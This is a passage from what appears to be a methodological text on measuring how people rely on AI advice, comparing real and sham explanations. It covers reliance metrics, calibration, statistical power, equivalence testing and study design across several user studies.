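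Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to lumping these together. When someone's answer matches the AI's from the start, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. It also makes an ethical difference whether an AI misled a doctor who had the right diagnosis or merely failed to correct a doctor who had the wrong one. They therefore leave out the cases of initial agreement and propose two measures:

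relative AI reliance = switches to the AI / cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = first answers kept / cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach 1 on both, since some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot. In the example without an explanation, relative AI reliance is 12 of 30, or 0.40, and relative self-reliance is 12 of 15, or 0.80.

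| | No explanation | Sham | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Switching | 33% | 53% | 53% |
| Over-reliance | 52% | 64% | 48% |
| Under-reliance | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 72% | 80% |

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, used together, clearly separate the sham explanation from the real one. Compared with no explanation, the sham improves one measure and worsens the other, while the real explanation improves both. Either measure alone can mislead, because people who always follow the AI score a perfect 1 on relative AI reliance, and people who always ignore it score a perfect 1 on relative self-reliance.

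### How a sham can raise accuracy

The sham group is three percentage points more accurate than the group without explanations, although a sham contains no information about which advice is good. This happens because the AI is better than the person. The sham raises the switching rate by 20 percentage points both when the AI is right (from 40% to 60%) and when it is wrong (from 20% to 40%). That adds six corrections in the 30 cases where the AI is right and three mistakes in the 15 where it is wrong. If the person had been the better judge, with the 30 and the 15 swapped, the same sham would have lowered accuracy by three points.

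Subtracting the switching rate for wrong advice from the rate for right advice gives a simple measure of whether people can tell them apart. The gap is 20 points without an explanation (40 − 20), 20 with the sham (60 − 40) and 60 with the real explanation (73 − 13). The choice of measure therefore decides what a sham-controlled study finds:

| Outcome | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
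| Agreement | +9 points | 0 |
| Final accuracy | +3 points | +8 points |
| Gap between switching to right and to wrong advice | 0 | +40 points |

The gap also needs a comparison group. People are often less sure of themselves when they are wrong, and unsure people switch more readily, so a gap can appear even if they learn nothing from the advice or its explanation. The 20-point gap in the no-explanation group is therefore the baseline, and only a larger gap is evidence for an explanation's benefit.

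People's accuracy can improve with AI advice even when they are poor at recognising good advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify 24 skin lesions each as benign or malignant, before and after AI advice. The dermatologists switched in 139 of the 1,384 cases in which the AI could have corrected them (10%), and in 82 of the 569 in which it could have misled them (14%). They followed bad advice somewhat more readily than good advice, but their accuracy still rose by about one percentage point because there were more than twice as many chances for a correction as for a mistake. Küper and colleagues also report slightly stronger reliance on correct advice than on incorrect advice, evidently using a different measure of reliance.

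The same caution applies to composite scores. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on following the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the researchers warn against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect. This problem is inherent in yes/no tasks, where following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice both give the right answer, so the share of appropriate decisions equals accuracy.

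Researchers can remove the AI's advantage by choosing cases on which it is no more accurate than the participants. When the two are equally accurate, the AI alone is right as often as the person alone is, so switching to the AI's advice more often, regardless of its quality, does not improve accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues came close to this in a test with about 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their classifier was right 86% of the time, but they picked 16 reviews per person so that it was wrong on half of them. This makes the test less realistic, because companies would not normally sell advice that is right only half the time.

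In that experiment, highlighting the words that mattered to the classifier raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not a significant change. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more, as relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. This conclusion is premature, because the evidence that people switched more selectively is weak. Switching rose by 9.3 points when the AI was right and by 2.4 points when it was wrong, a difference of 6.9 points. Their test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 6 points for this difference, if the two measures vary independently. The highlights may have helped people recognise good advice, but the data are also compatible with people becoming more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right, an effect that sham highlights might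 also have produced.

### Explanations that persuade

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) shows why researchers should report reliance on right and wrong advice separately. In this experiment, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

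Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive texts to make people follow the AI more and be less accurate, but found neither pattern. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the AI's prediction alone. The increase was close to significant with the mildly persuasive text. The effect was weaker with the extreme text, perhaps because readers found its exaggerations unconvincing.

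The AI was right 70% of the time, so following it more often should have raised accuracy. If people had followed it 10 percentage points more often on right and wrong predictions alike, they would have gained 7 correct answers per 100 cases and lost 3. For accuracy to stay level, reliance has to rise about 2.3 times (70/30) as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. When Marusich and colleagues separated the trials by whether the AI was right, they found that wrong predictions did account for much of the increase. With the prediction alone, participants were fairly good at following the AI more when it was right, and explanations seemed to weaken this ability.

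The researchers had not planned the split in advance, so it needs replication. The experiment also had no sham condition, such as showing an explanation generated for a different pupil or earner, so the increase could come entirely from the presence of an explanation, regardless of its content. GPT-4o was already dated when the results came out, but the team found in text analyses that newer models produced similar explanations, and doubts that using them would change the pattern much.

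Researchers had seen a similar pattern before explanations by language models were common. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on sentiment judgments and on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) later reanalysed this experiment in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

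### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places?

Guo and colleagues think this diagnosis confuses following an AI too often or too seldom overall with following it in the wrong cases. The usual measures don't separate these two failures, so they can support opposite conclusions. In the restaurant example, the sham group scores 72, compared with 60 for the person alone and 75 for the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. But 16 of the group's 28 errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

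To separate the failures, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. In the example, a decision-maker who can't look at individual cases does best by always following the AI, which gives a baseline score of 75. One who could pick the right answer in every disagreement would score 90, because the person and the AI are both wrong in ten cases. This benchmark requires switching to the AI's answer in 30 of the 45 disagreements, or 67%. Switching less often than that is under-reliance, and switching more often is over-reliance.

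The next step is to calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score with only as many switches as the real people made. The group without explanations switched 15 times. If all 15 switches had been in cases where only the AI was right, the score would have been 75 (60 + 15). The 15 points between 90 and 75 are the *reliance loss*, which comes from switching the wrong number of times. The 6 points between 75 and the actual score of 69 are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching in the wrong cases.

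| | No explanation | Sham | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Best score with the same number of switches | 75 | 84 | 84 |
| Actual score | 69 | 72 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 | 12 | 4 |

The sham and real explanations have the same reliance loss because both groups switched 24 times, so the eight-point difference between them is all discrimination loss. Compared with no explanation, the sham gains nine points because people rely on the advice closer to the right amount, but loses six through misplaced switches. Each misplaced switch loses two points, because the person gives up a right answer and leaves one of their own mistakes uncorrected.

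Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here 15 points, to compare different tasks. They also calculate in payoffs rather than counts of right and wrong decisions. Someone who chooses the AI's answer over their own when both were about equally likely to be right makes a smaller error than someone who ignores an AI that was almost certainly right, but a yes/no measure of over-reliance treats the two errors alike.

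In the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so an explanation that lowered trust in general would have helped little. Guo and colleagues suggest explaining when the AI tends to be right, instead of using explanations such as feature attributions, which describe how it reached its answer.

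They found a different problem in a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from considering the participants' answers. Lai and Tan had ranked several kinds of help by participants' accuracy and by how often participants accepted the AI's answer. The two rankings matched, but they almost had to because the AI was so much more accurate than the participants.

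The method's weak point is its benchmark. A score of 90 is achievable only if something in each review reveals whether the person or the AI is right. If nothing does, the best strategy is to follow the AI every time, the benchmark drops to 75, and people cannot get better at telling when the AI is right. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases and letting the ideal decision-maker learn only in which groups it is better to follow the AI. They report that their conclusions hold under both benchmarks.

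### What one-step and two-step procedures can measure

In a *one-step procedure*, people see the case and the advice together and decide once, as in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. Researchers can use this procedure to measure agreement, accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance. They can't calculate switching or the two relative measures for individual decisions, because they don't know what each participant would have answered alone.

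Researchers can still estimate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for a whole group by adding participants who work without any AI. In the example, unaided people would match the AI in 45 of the 75 cases where it is right, and people who see the advice match it in 57. The advice therefore corrects 12 of the 30 cases that unaided people get wrong, which gives the same relative AI reliance of 0.40. When the advice is wrong, matches rise from 10 to 13 of 25 cases. The advice therefore misleads people in 3 of the 15 cases that unaided people get right, which gives the same relative self-reliance of 0.80. This works if participants are randomly assigned to groups and seeing the advice never makes anyone switch away from the AI's answer.

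The two-step procedure is more direct, but asking for a first answer may change what people do next, because they then have a position to defend. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 participants to predict whether university students would drop out. The longer participants took over their first decision, the less likely they were to switch. The researchers suspect that people grow attached to an answer they have thought about. If so, the procedure may reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

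Direct comparisons of the two procedures have had mixed results. Spillner and colleagues cite three. In a study of medical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), people agreed with the AI less often in two steps than in one. Green and Chen (2019) found that two steps improved the joint performance of person and AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested two steps as one of several ways to force people to think. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the procedures in another experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, on predicting re-arrests, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

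A comparison between sham and real explanations is fair whether participants see the AI's advice at once or form their own opinion first, as long as all groups follow the same procedure. However, the size of the effects in two-step studies may not carry over to a product that shows its advice at once. Forming an opinion first could make people less susceptible to empty reasons in particular, in which case two-step studies would underestimate the presence effect. A study could check this by adding a sham group and a control group that see the advice in a single step.

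People also pay little attention to explanations when they have no reason to doubt the advice. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, on an easy case where the AI confirmed everyone's first answer, and 87% of the participants who got this test missed the instruction. People who don't read an explanation can't tell a real one from a sham, so any effect of the explanation's content has to come mainly from cases where the AI and the participant disagree.

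In those disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among participants with no AI experience who read written explanations, the figures were 77% and 73%. Their relative AI reliance was high, but they followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice.

### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is:

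weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a flat rents for €1,000, the AI's estimate is €1,400 and the person's final answer is €1,300, they have moved €300 of the €400 towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

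Like agreement, the weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was good. If the person and the AI make independent errors with no tendency to guess too high or too low, the best constant weight is

(person's error)² / ((person's error)² + (AI's error)²)

where the errors are standard deviations. With errors of €200 for the person and €100 for the AI, the best weight is 0.8. A sham that raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the typical error of the final answer from about €143 to €100, although it had taught people nothing about rents or about the AI. To detect a content effect, researchers should check whether people give more weight to the AI's better estimates than to its worse ones.

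### Confidence and calibration

*Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. People who are 80% sure of each answer are well calibrated if 80% of those answers are right. The same idea applies to trust in an AI. Participants who think the AI is right 90% of the time trust it too much if it is right 75% of the time.

A common score for stated probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average of

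(stated probability of being right − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Let the sham group and the real-explanation group both say that they are 80% sure of every final answer. The real-explanation group, which is right 80% of the time, scores 0.160. The sham group is right only 72% of the time and scores 0.208. It would be tempting to call the difference of 0.048 poor calibration, but when everyone states the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

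Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

For the sham group, these are 0.0064 and 0.2016. Overconfidence accounts for only 0.0064 of the difference between the groups, and the rest arises because the sham group got more answers wrong. To show whether an explanation creates unearned confidence, researchers should therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is 8 points for the sham group and zero for the other. In the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, so this value must have risen, though analysts who had been too cautious would have become better calibrated.

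Many studies ask for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, but these ratings aren't probabilities. Marusich and colleagues instead tested whether participants were right more often when they felt more confident. They found that participants were, and that the style of explanation made no detectable difference. This test shows whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but someone who picks 7 when right and 6 when wrong would pass it despite being far too sure of the wrong answers.

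### The same word for different measures

Researchers don't agree on which of these measures to use, or even on what their names mean. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Ten looked only at whether final decisions followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two measured how strongly the technology dominates the person. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this approach uses odds ratios instead of proportions.

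These approaches give the same behaviour different names. Switching from a wrong initial answer to the AI's correct one is "appropriate reliance" in the first approach, "correct AI reliance" for Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance approach. Schemmer and colleagues reserve "appropriate reliance" for results in which the person and AI together outperform either alone. In the restaurant example, only the group with the real explanation achieves this.

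Even a single term can refer to different calculations. The formula for over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis list divides the right answers that people abandoned by all initial disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues' approach divides them by the cases in which only the person was right:

| Over-reliance as a share of | No explanation | Sham | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice (includes mistakes the person had already made) | 52% | 64% | 48% |
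| Cases where only the person was right | 20% | 40% | 13% |
| All initial disagreements | 7% | 13% | 4% |

The sham explanation does worst in every row, but "13% over-reliance" in two papers could describe a sham explanation in one and a real explanation in the other. Researchers can prevent this confusion by publishing the raw counts of first answers, advice and final answers, so that anyone can calculate every measure for yes/no decisions.

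Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, reported by 16 studies, followed by over-reliance, reported by 13. Only eight of those 13 also reported under-reliance. In the other five, a warning that made people ignore the AI altogether would look like a success because it would eliminate over-reliance, even though people would also lose every correction the AI could have offered.

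## How many participants does it take to tell a real explanation from a sham one?

A study may find no significant difference between a real explanation and a sham one because the content of the explanation doesn't matter, or because the study had too few participants to detect its effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

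The earlier trust ratings were 3.7 with a real explanation and 3.6 with a placebic sentence. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the content effect (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) runs from −0.84 to 1.04. This interval includes both zero and 0.9, the large content effect in the example with the absurd heatmap.

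Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for proof of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

Lukassen and colleagues also go beyond their data when they conclude that their LLM readers became more confident because a text was present, whatever its content. On the scale of their statistical model, real texts raised confidence by 1.10 and shuffled texts by 0.68. The difference of 0.42 was not significant (p = 0.12), but it is more than a third of the total effect. The presence effect also fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). These results are consistent with content having no effect on the readers' confidence or a substantial one.

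### Power

*Power* is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people this takes depends on the *standardised difference*, d:

d = (average with the real explanation − average with the sham) / standard deviation of individual scores

participants per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

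| True difference (d) | Participants per group |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |

With ten people per group, as in the study by Eiband and colleagues, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. If trust scores had a standard deviation of one point and the real explanation scored 3.7, the sham would have to score about 2.45 or lower. If the true difference were 0.5 points, the study would have only about a one-in-five chance of a significant result.

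The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on the sham. In the trust example, it takes 20 people per group to tell the real explanation from the absurd heatmap, but 1,568 per group to tell it from the placebic sentence. This gives a team with a small budget a reason to choose a bad sham.

Few researchers in the field seem to calculate how many participants they need. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 126 quantitative user studies from 2012 to 2022 and found that 111 reported no power analysis. Researchers also can't simply reuse a number from another study. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) presents software for running user studies and tests it on 371 people, about 30 per condition. Its developers used the responses for a power analysis but caution that the results don't apply directly to other experiments, because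 the number of participants needed depends on how noisy or complex the dataset is and on which explanation methods and measures are compared.

Showing that presence matters *more* than content takes more people still. It isn't enough that the presence effect is significant and the content effect is not, since the two may be almost the same size. Researchers have to test the difference between them:

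(sham − none) − (real − sham) = 2 × sham − none − real

Because the sham group's average counts twice, this quantity has three times the variance of a simple difference between two groups. Detecting a difference of the same size therefore takes three times as many people per group.

### Testing for equivalence

A study can show that a difference is too small to matter, even though no sample can prove that it is exactly zero. Drug researchers developed *equivalence testing* for this purpose, for instance to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

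Researchers first choose an *equivalence bound*, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run *two one-sided tests*. With a bound of 0.2, one test checks whether the true difference is above −0.2 and the other whether it is below +0.2. If both are significant, the researchers can call the explanations equivalent within that bound. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2.

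In each row of the next table, the real explanation scores 0.1 higher than the sham:

| People per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.2? | Equivalent within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.84 to 1.04 | −0.68 to 0.88 | No | No | No |
| 100 | −0.18 to 0.38 | −0.13 to 0.33 | No | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

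With ten people per group, the study is inconclusive because it finds neither a difference nor equivalence. The confidence interval is too wide to fit between −0.5 and 0.5, even if the two averages are identical. With 1,000 people per group, the study finds both a difference and equivalence, which means the content of the explanation has an effect, but a very small one.

Larger studies can be inconclusive too. In the pension study by Shymanski and colleagues, which had 63 people per group, participants rated how much the AI's explanations had helped them. The ratings of real and placebic explanations were neither significantly different (p = 0.091) nor significantly equivalent (p = 0.416).

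Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than showing a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires about 69 people per group for an equivalence bound of 0.5 standard deviations and 429 for a bound of 0.2, according to Lakens. If real explanations are better by 0.1 standard deviations, the bound of 0.2 requires about 1,240 people per group, because the true difference is closer to the bound.

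### Choosing the bound

A wider bound makes equivalence easier to claim. With the same data, the study with 100 people per group passes the equivalence test at a bound of 0.5 but fails it at 0.3.

In the pension test, Shymanski and colleagues set the equivalence bound at half a year of average error in the chosen retirement age. The group without explanations was off by 2.87 years and the placebic group by 3.05, and the two met the criterion for equivalence. The group with real explanations was off by 2.52 years, 0.35 years less than the group without any, so by the same standard the improvement would be too small to matter. It might still have mattered to participants, because each year of error reduced their bonus for that choice by a quarter of the maximum.

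Other fields have the same problem. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* treats four versions of a test as interchangeable because their response times differ by less than 0.6 standard deviations, a threshold it describes as a medium effect.

A better bound comes from what people notice or care about. Patients with back pain report feeling "slightly better" only when their pain falls by about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, so *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimetres as an example of the smallest difference worth detecting. Studies of explanations have no agreed threshold like this for trust ratings. For accuracy, researchers could ask how many errors a real explanation must prevent to be worth building.

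If researchers have no better basis for choosing an equivalence bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 people per group, this gives a bound of about 0.41. The drawback is that smaller studies get wider bounds, so Lakens wants any abstract that claims equivalence to state the bound as well.

### The Bayesian counterpart

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible different effect sizes are before the study, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*, which describes their plausibility afterwards. Researchers choose a *region of practical equivalence*, which plays the same role as the equivalence bounds, and calculate how much of the posterior lies inside it. For the study with 100 people per group and a prior that favours no particular value, about 74% of the posterior lies within 0.2 of zero, 92% within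 0.3 and over 99% within 0.5.

Lukassen and colleagues used this method to compare how accurately their LLM readers judged forecasts with real and shuffled texts. They counted odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 as practically no effect. For an accuracy of 40%, that range runs from about 36% to about 44%. To claim equivalence, they required 95% of the posterior to lie in this range, but only 43% did, which they acknowledge is too little. The conventional test gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons, but this does not show that the texts worked equally well.

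The width of the region is as open to dispute as an equivalence bound. *Is there a bilingual advantage in the ANT task?*, a study of children's attention, therefore plots the share of the posterior inside the region for many widths, so that readers can apply their own standard.

### Many decisions from the same person

Most experiments on reliance collect many decisions per person, which makes them look larger than they are. If 63 people judge 20 reviews each, the researchers have 1,260 decisions. But some people follow the AI almost every time and others hardly ever do, so a person's twentieth decision adds little to what the first 19 have revealed. The number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is

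number of decisions / (1 + (decisions per person − 1) × within-person correlation)

With a within-person correlation of 0.2, the 1,260 decisions carry about as much information as 262 independent ones. Doubling the reviews per person to 40 raises the equivalent number only to 286, while doubling the number of people raises it to 525.

In the restaurant example, people were right 80% of the time with the real explanation and 72% with the sham. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 443 independent decisions per group. If each person judges 20 reviews, researchers who ignored the correlation among one person's decisions would recruit 23 people per group, but they would need about 107.

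The error can also make published results look more certain than they are. In the OpenHEXAI benchmark, people judged credit cases correctly 62% of the time when they saw only the AI's prediction and 76% when they also saw SHAP scores. The reported standard errors of 0.02 are consistent with treating about 600 decisions per condition as independent. On that basis, the improvement is about five standard errors, but it would be just over two if the within-person correlation were 0.2.

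*Mixed-effects models* handle this by estimating a separate baseline for each person alongside the effect of the explanation. They can also estimate a baseline for each case, since some reviews are easier than others. Without baselines for each case, researchers may mistake a quirk of their 20 reviews for an effect that would hold for other reviews. Lukassen and colleagues included a baseline for each of the 60 weeks in their forecasts.

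Measures based on disagreements use even less data. In a set of 20 restaurant reviews, the person starts out right and the AI is wrong on only three, on average, so relative self-reliance is calculated from about three decisions per person.

### One condition per person, or all of them?

A study can show each participant only one condition (a *between-person design*) or all of them (a *within-person design*). Rong and colleagues found that about 55% of the studies they reviewed used a between-person design, 30% a within-person design and 15% a mixture.

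Within-person designs need far fewer people because they compare each person with themselves, which removes stable differences between people, such as a general distrust of computers. If participants' scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 32 people in total, compared with 126 split between two groups.

This saving is risky in a study with shams. Someone who sees real explanations first may learn how the AI works and use this knowledge when the explanations are shams later. The sham then appears to work better than it does, and the measured effect of content on accuracy shrinks. For trust ratings, the bias can go the other way. A person who has just read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" will easily notice that "This move is the most advantageous" is empty, and may rate it lower than someone who never saw a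 real explanation.

Rong and colleagues recommend putting the conditions in random order, and mention a Latin square, in which each condition appears equally often in each position. With three conditions, three orders are enough: none–sham–real, sham–real–none and real–none–sham. But in these orders the sham never comes directly after the real explanation, so it is better to use all six possible orders. Even this spreads the carry-over evenly across participants but doesn't remove it. Researchers can check for carry-over by analysing only the first condition each person saw, although this leaves a much smaller between-person study.

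Within-person and between-person designs can also produce different results. Rong and colleagues list a study in which explanations affected the perceived fairness of a system in a within-person comparison but not in a between-person one. The within-person comparison may have had more statistical power, or people may have noticed differences they would have missed with only one version. Users of a real product normally see one version, so between-person designs are more realistic for ratings.

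A mixed design avoids showing anyone both kinds of explanation. All participants first work without explanations, then half get real ones and half get sham ones. If scores from the two stages correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the first score reduces the number of participants required per group from 63 to about 47.

### What to fix before collecting data

Researchers can *preregister* a study by publishing their plan before they collect any data. In a study with a sham, they should first name the primary contrast, such as real against shuffled explanations on final accuracy. The earlier table of reliance measures has seven rows, and each can be tested for a presence effect and a content effect. If these 14 comparisons were independent and no true effect existed, the chance of at least one significant result would be about even.

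The plan should also specify the sham explanation, either by its exact wording or by the procedure for drawing it. Otherwise, researchers could try several shams in pilot studies and keep the one that makes their own explanation look best. The plan should state and justify the equivalence bound too, because anyone who has seen the confidence interval can choose a bound just wide enough to contain it.

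Finally, the plan should state which participants the researchers will exclude. Attention checks are safest before the first explanation appears, because later checks could remove more people from the sham group if the empty explanations bore them.

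## Do people report as much trust after empty explanations as after real ones?

Sometimes they do, but the studies are small and their results conflict. Compared with no explanation, sham explanations have raised *stated trust* (trust as people report it in a questionnaire) in some experiments, left it unchanged in others and lowered it in a few. This may be partly because the shams vary so much. Some use statistics or assurances of good results, while others highlight part of an image's background, such as the grass behind a dog.

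### The meal app

Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a phone with their mock nutrition app. The participants were German, aged 22 to 43, and all had a background in IT. They had to put together a diet plan for their fictional mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose four to six kilos in three months. Ten people used the app without explanations, ten with placebic ones and ten with real ones. They then rated statements about the app from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

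Because the groups were so small, the researchers described the answers without testing for significance. For four of the five statements about trust, the median was higher with either kind of explanation than with none. For the fifth, on whether the information was believable, it was 4 in every group. Medians are coarse on a five-point scale, but the researchers also published how many people gave each answer, which allows averages:

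| Statement (shortened) | None | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm gives truthful information | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| The information is believable | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of the five | 3.30 | 3.96 | 4.18 |

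Trust was 0.66 points higher with placebic explanations than with none (the presence effect), and another 0.22 points higher with real explanations (the content effect), so three quarters of the gain in trust came with the placebic text. The real explanations did best on the most direct statement, which was about trusting the algorithm and its recommendations. Six of ten people strongly agreed with it after real explanations, three after placebic ones and nobody without an explanation. The content effect on this statement is 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The data are therefore consistent with equal trust, but also with a large advantage for real explanations.

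Placebic explanations also left people feeling informed. After reading them, eight of ten people agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of ten after real explanations and two of ten without any. Four of the six who agreed after real explanations did so strongly, but none of the eight did. People who work with software may have filled in the gaps themselves, since they can guess what an app does with someone's height and weight. A sentence saying that the algorithm needs these details may remind them of what they already know.

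### The salad

Eiband and colleagues also included a recommendation that conflicted with the user's preferences. The mother in the scenario liked salad least and wanted to eat something else, provided that this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. None of the ten participants in the group without explanations chose the salad, and all ten gave the mother's dislike as their reason. Four of ten chose it in both the placebic group and the real-explanation group.

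Four people in each group chose the salad, but for different reasons. Those in the placebic group said they wanted the best result for the mother and put the algorithm's recommendation above her tastes. Those in the real-explanation group cited the system's certainty, a figure that only their group saw. Five others in that group also noticed the high certainty but thought the salad's advantage over the alternatives was too small to overrule her. In the placebic group, three people respected her wishes although they knew the algorithm predicted a better result from the salad, and three thought they had too little information to go against her.

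That promise confounds the experiment. The placebic group read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". Only the second half of this sentence is empty. The first half was relevant to the decision, because the mother had made her choice of lunch depend on how much it would affect her result, and the group without explanations didn't see this promise. The promise alone could therefore account for some of the placebic group's extra trust and all four of its salads. A difference of four to zero between groups of ten would also arise by chance about 9% of the time.

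### The maths website

Ooge and colleagues used a sham explanation with no such promise. On their website, Wiski, 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 solved five maths exercises, and after each one a page recommended what to do next. Twelve pupils saw a real explanation for the recommendation, 12 saw only a statement that Wiski's algorithm had calculated it, and 13 saw no explanation. The pupils then answered questions about trust on a seven-point scale.

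The placebo did not significantly raise stated trust on any measure compared with no explanation, and all p-values were at least 0.69 except those for perceived transparency and integrity. Ooge and colleagues combined pupils' ratings of the site's competence, benevolence, integrity and transparency with their intention to return. On this combined measure, a randomly chosen pupil who saw the real explanation had a 77% chance of scoring higher than one who saw the placebo (p = 0.013).

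The evidence for this content effect is weaker than the combined score suggests. Perceived transparency makes up a third of that score, and a real explanation should raise it whether or not people trust the site more. On the single question about trust in Wiski's recommendations, pupils who saw the real explanation did not give significantly higher ratings than either control group. Ooge and colleagues suspect that the pupils already trusted the site for other reasons, such as the quality of its exercises, since most ratings on this question were fairly high in all three groups. They also ran eight one-sided tests against the placebo, and none of the results would have been significant under a strict correction for that number of tests.

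Pupils who saw no explanation accepted fewer recommended exercises than those who saw the placebo (p = 0.039), although the two groups reported similar trust in their questionnaires.

Ooge and colleagues suggest that the small samples, the different setting and the different questionnaires may explain why their result differs from that of the meal app study. The small samples alone could explain the difference. With 12 or 13 pupils per group, a result close to zero is still compatible with a presence effect of up to about one standard deviation. In the meal app study, the presence effect ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations across the five statements. A true effect of 0.8, for example, would fit both studies reasonably well.

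### Highlights in the wrong place

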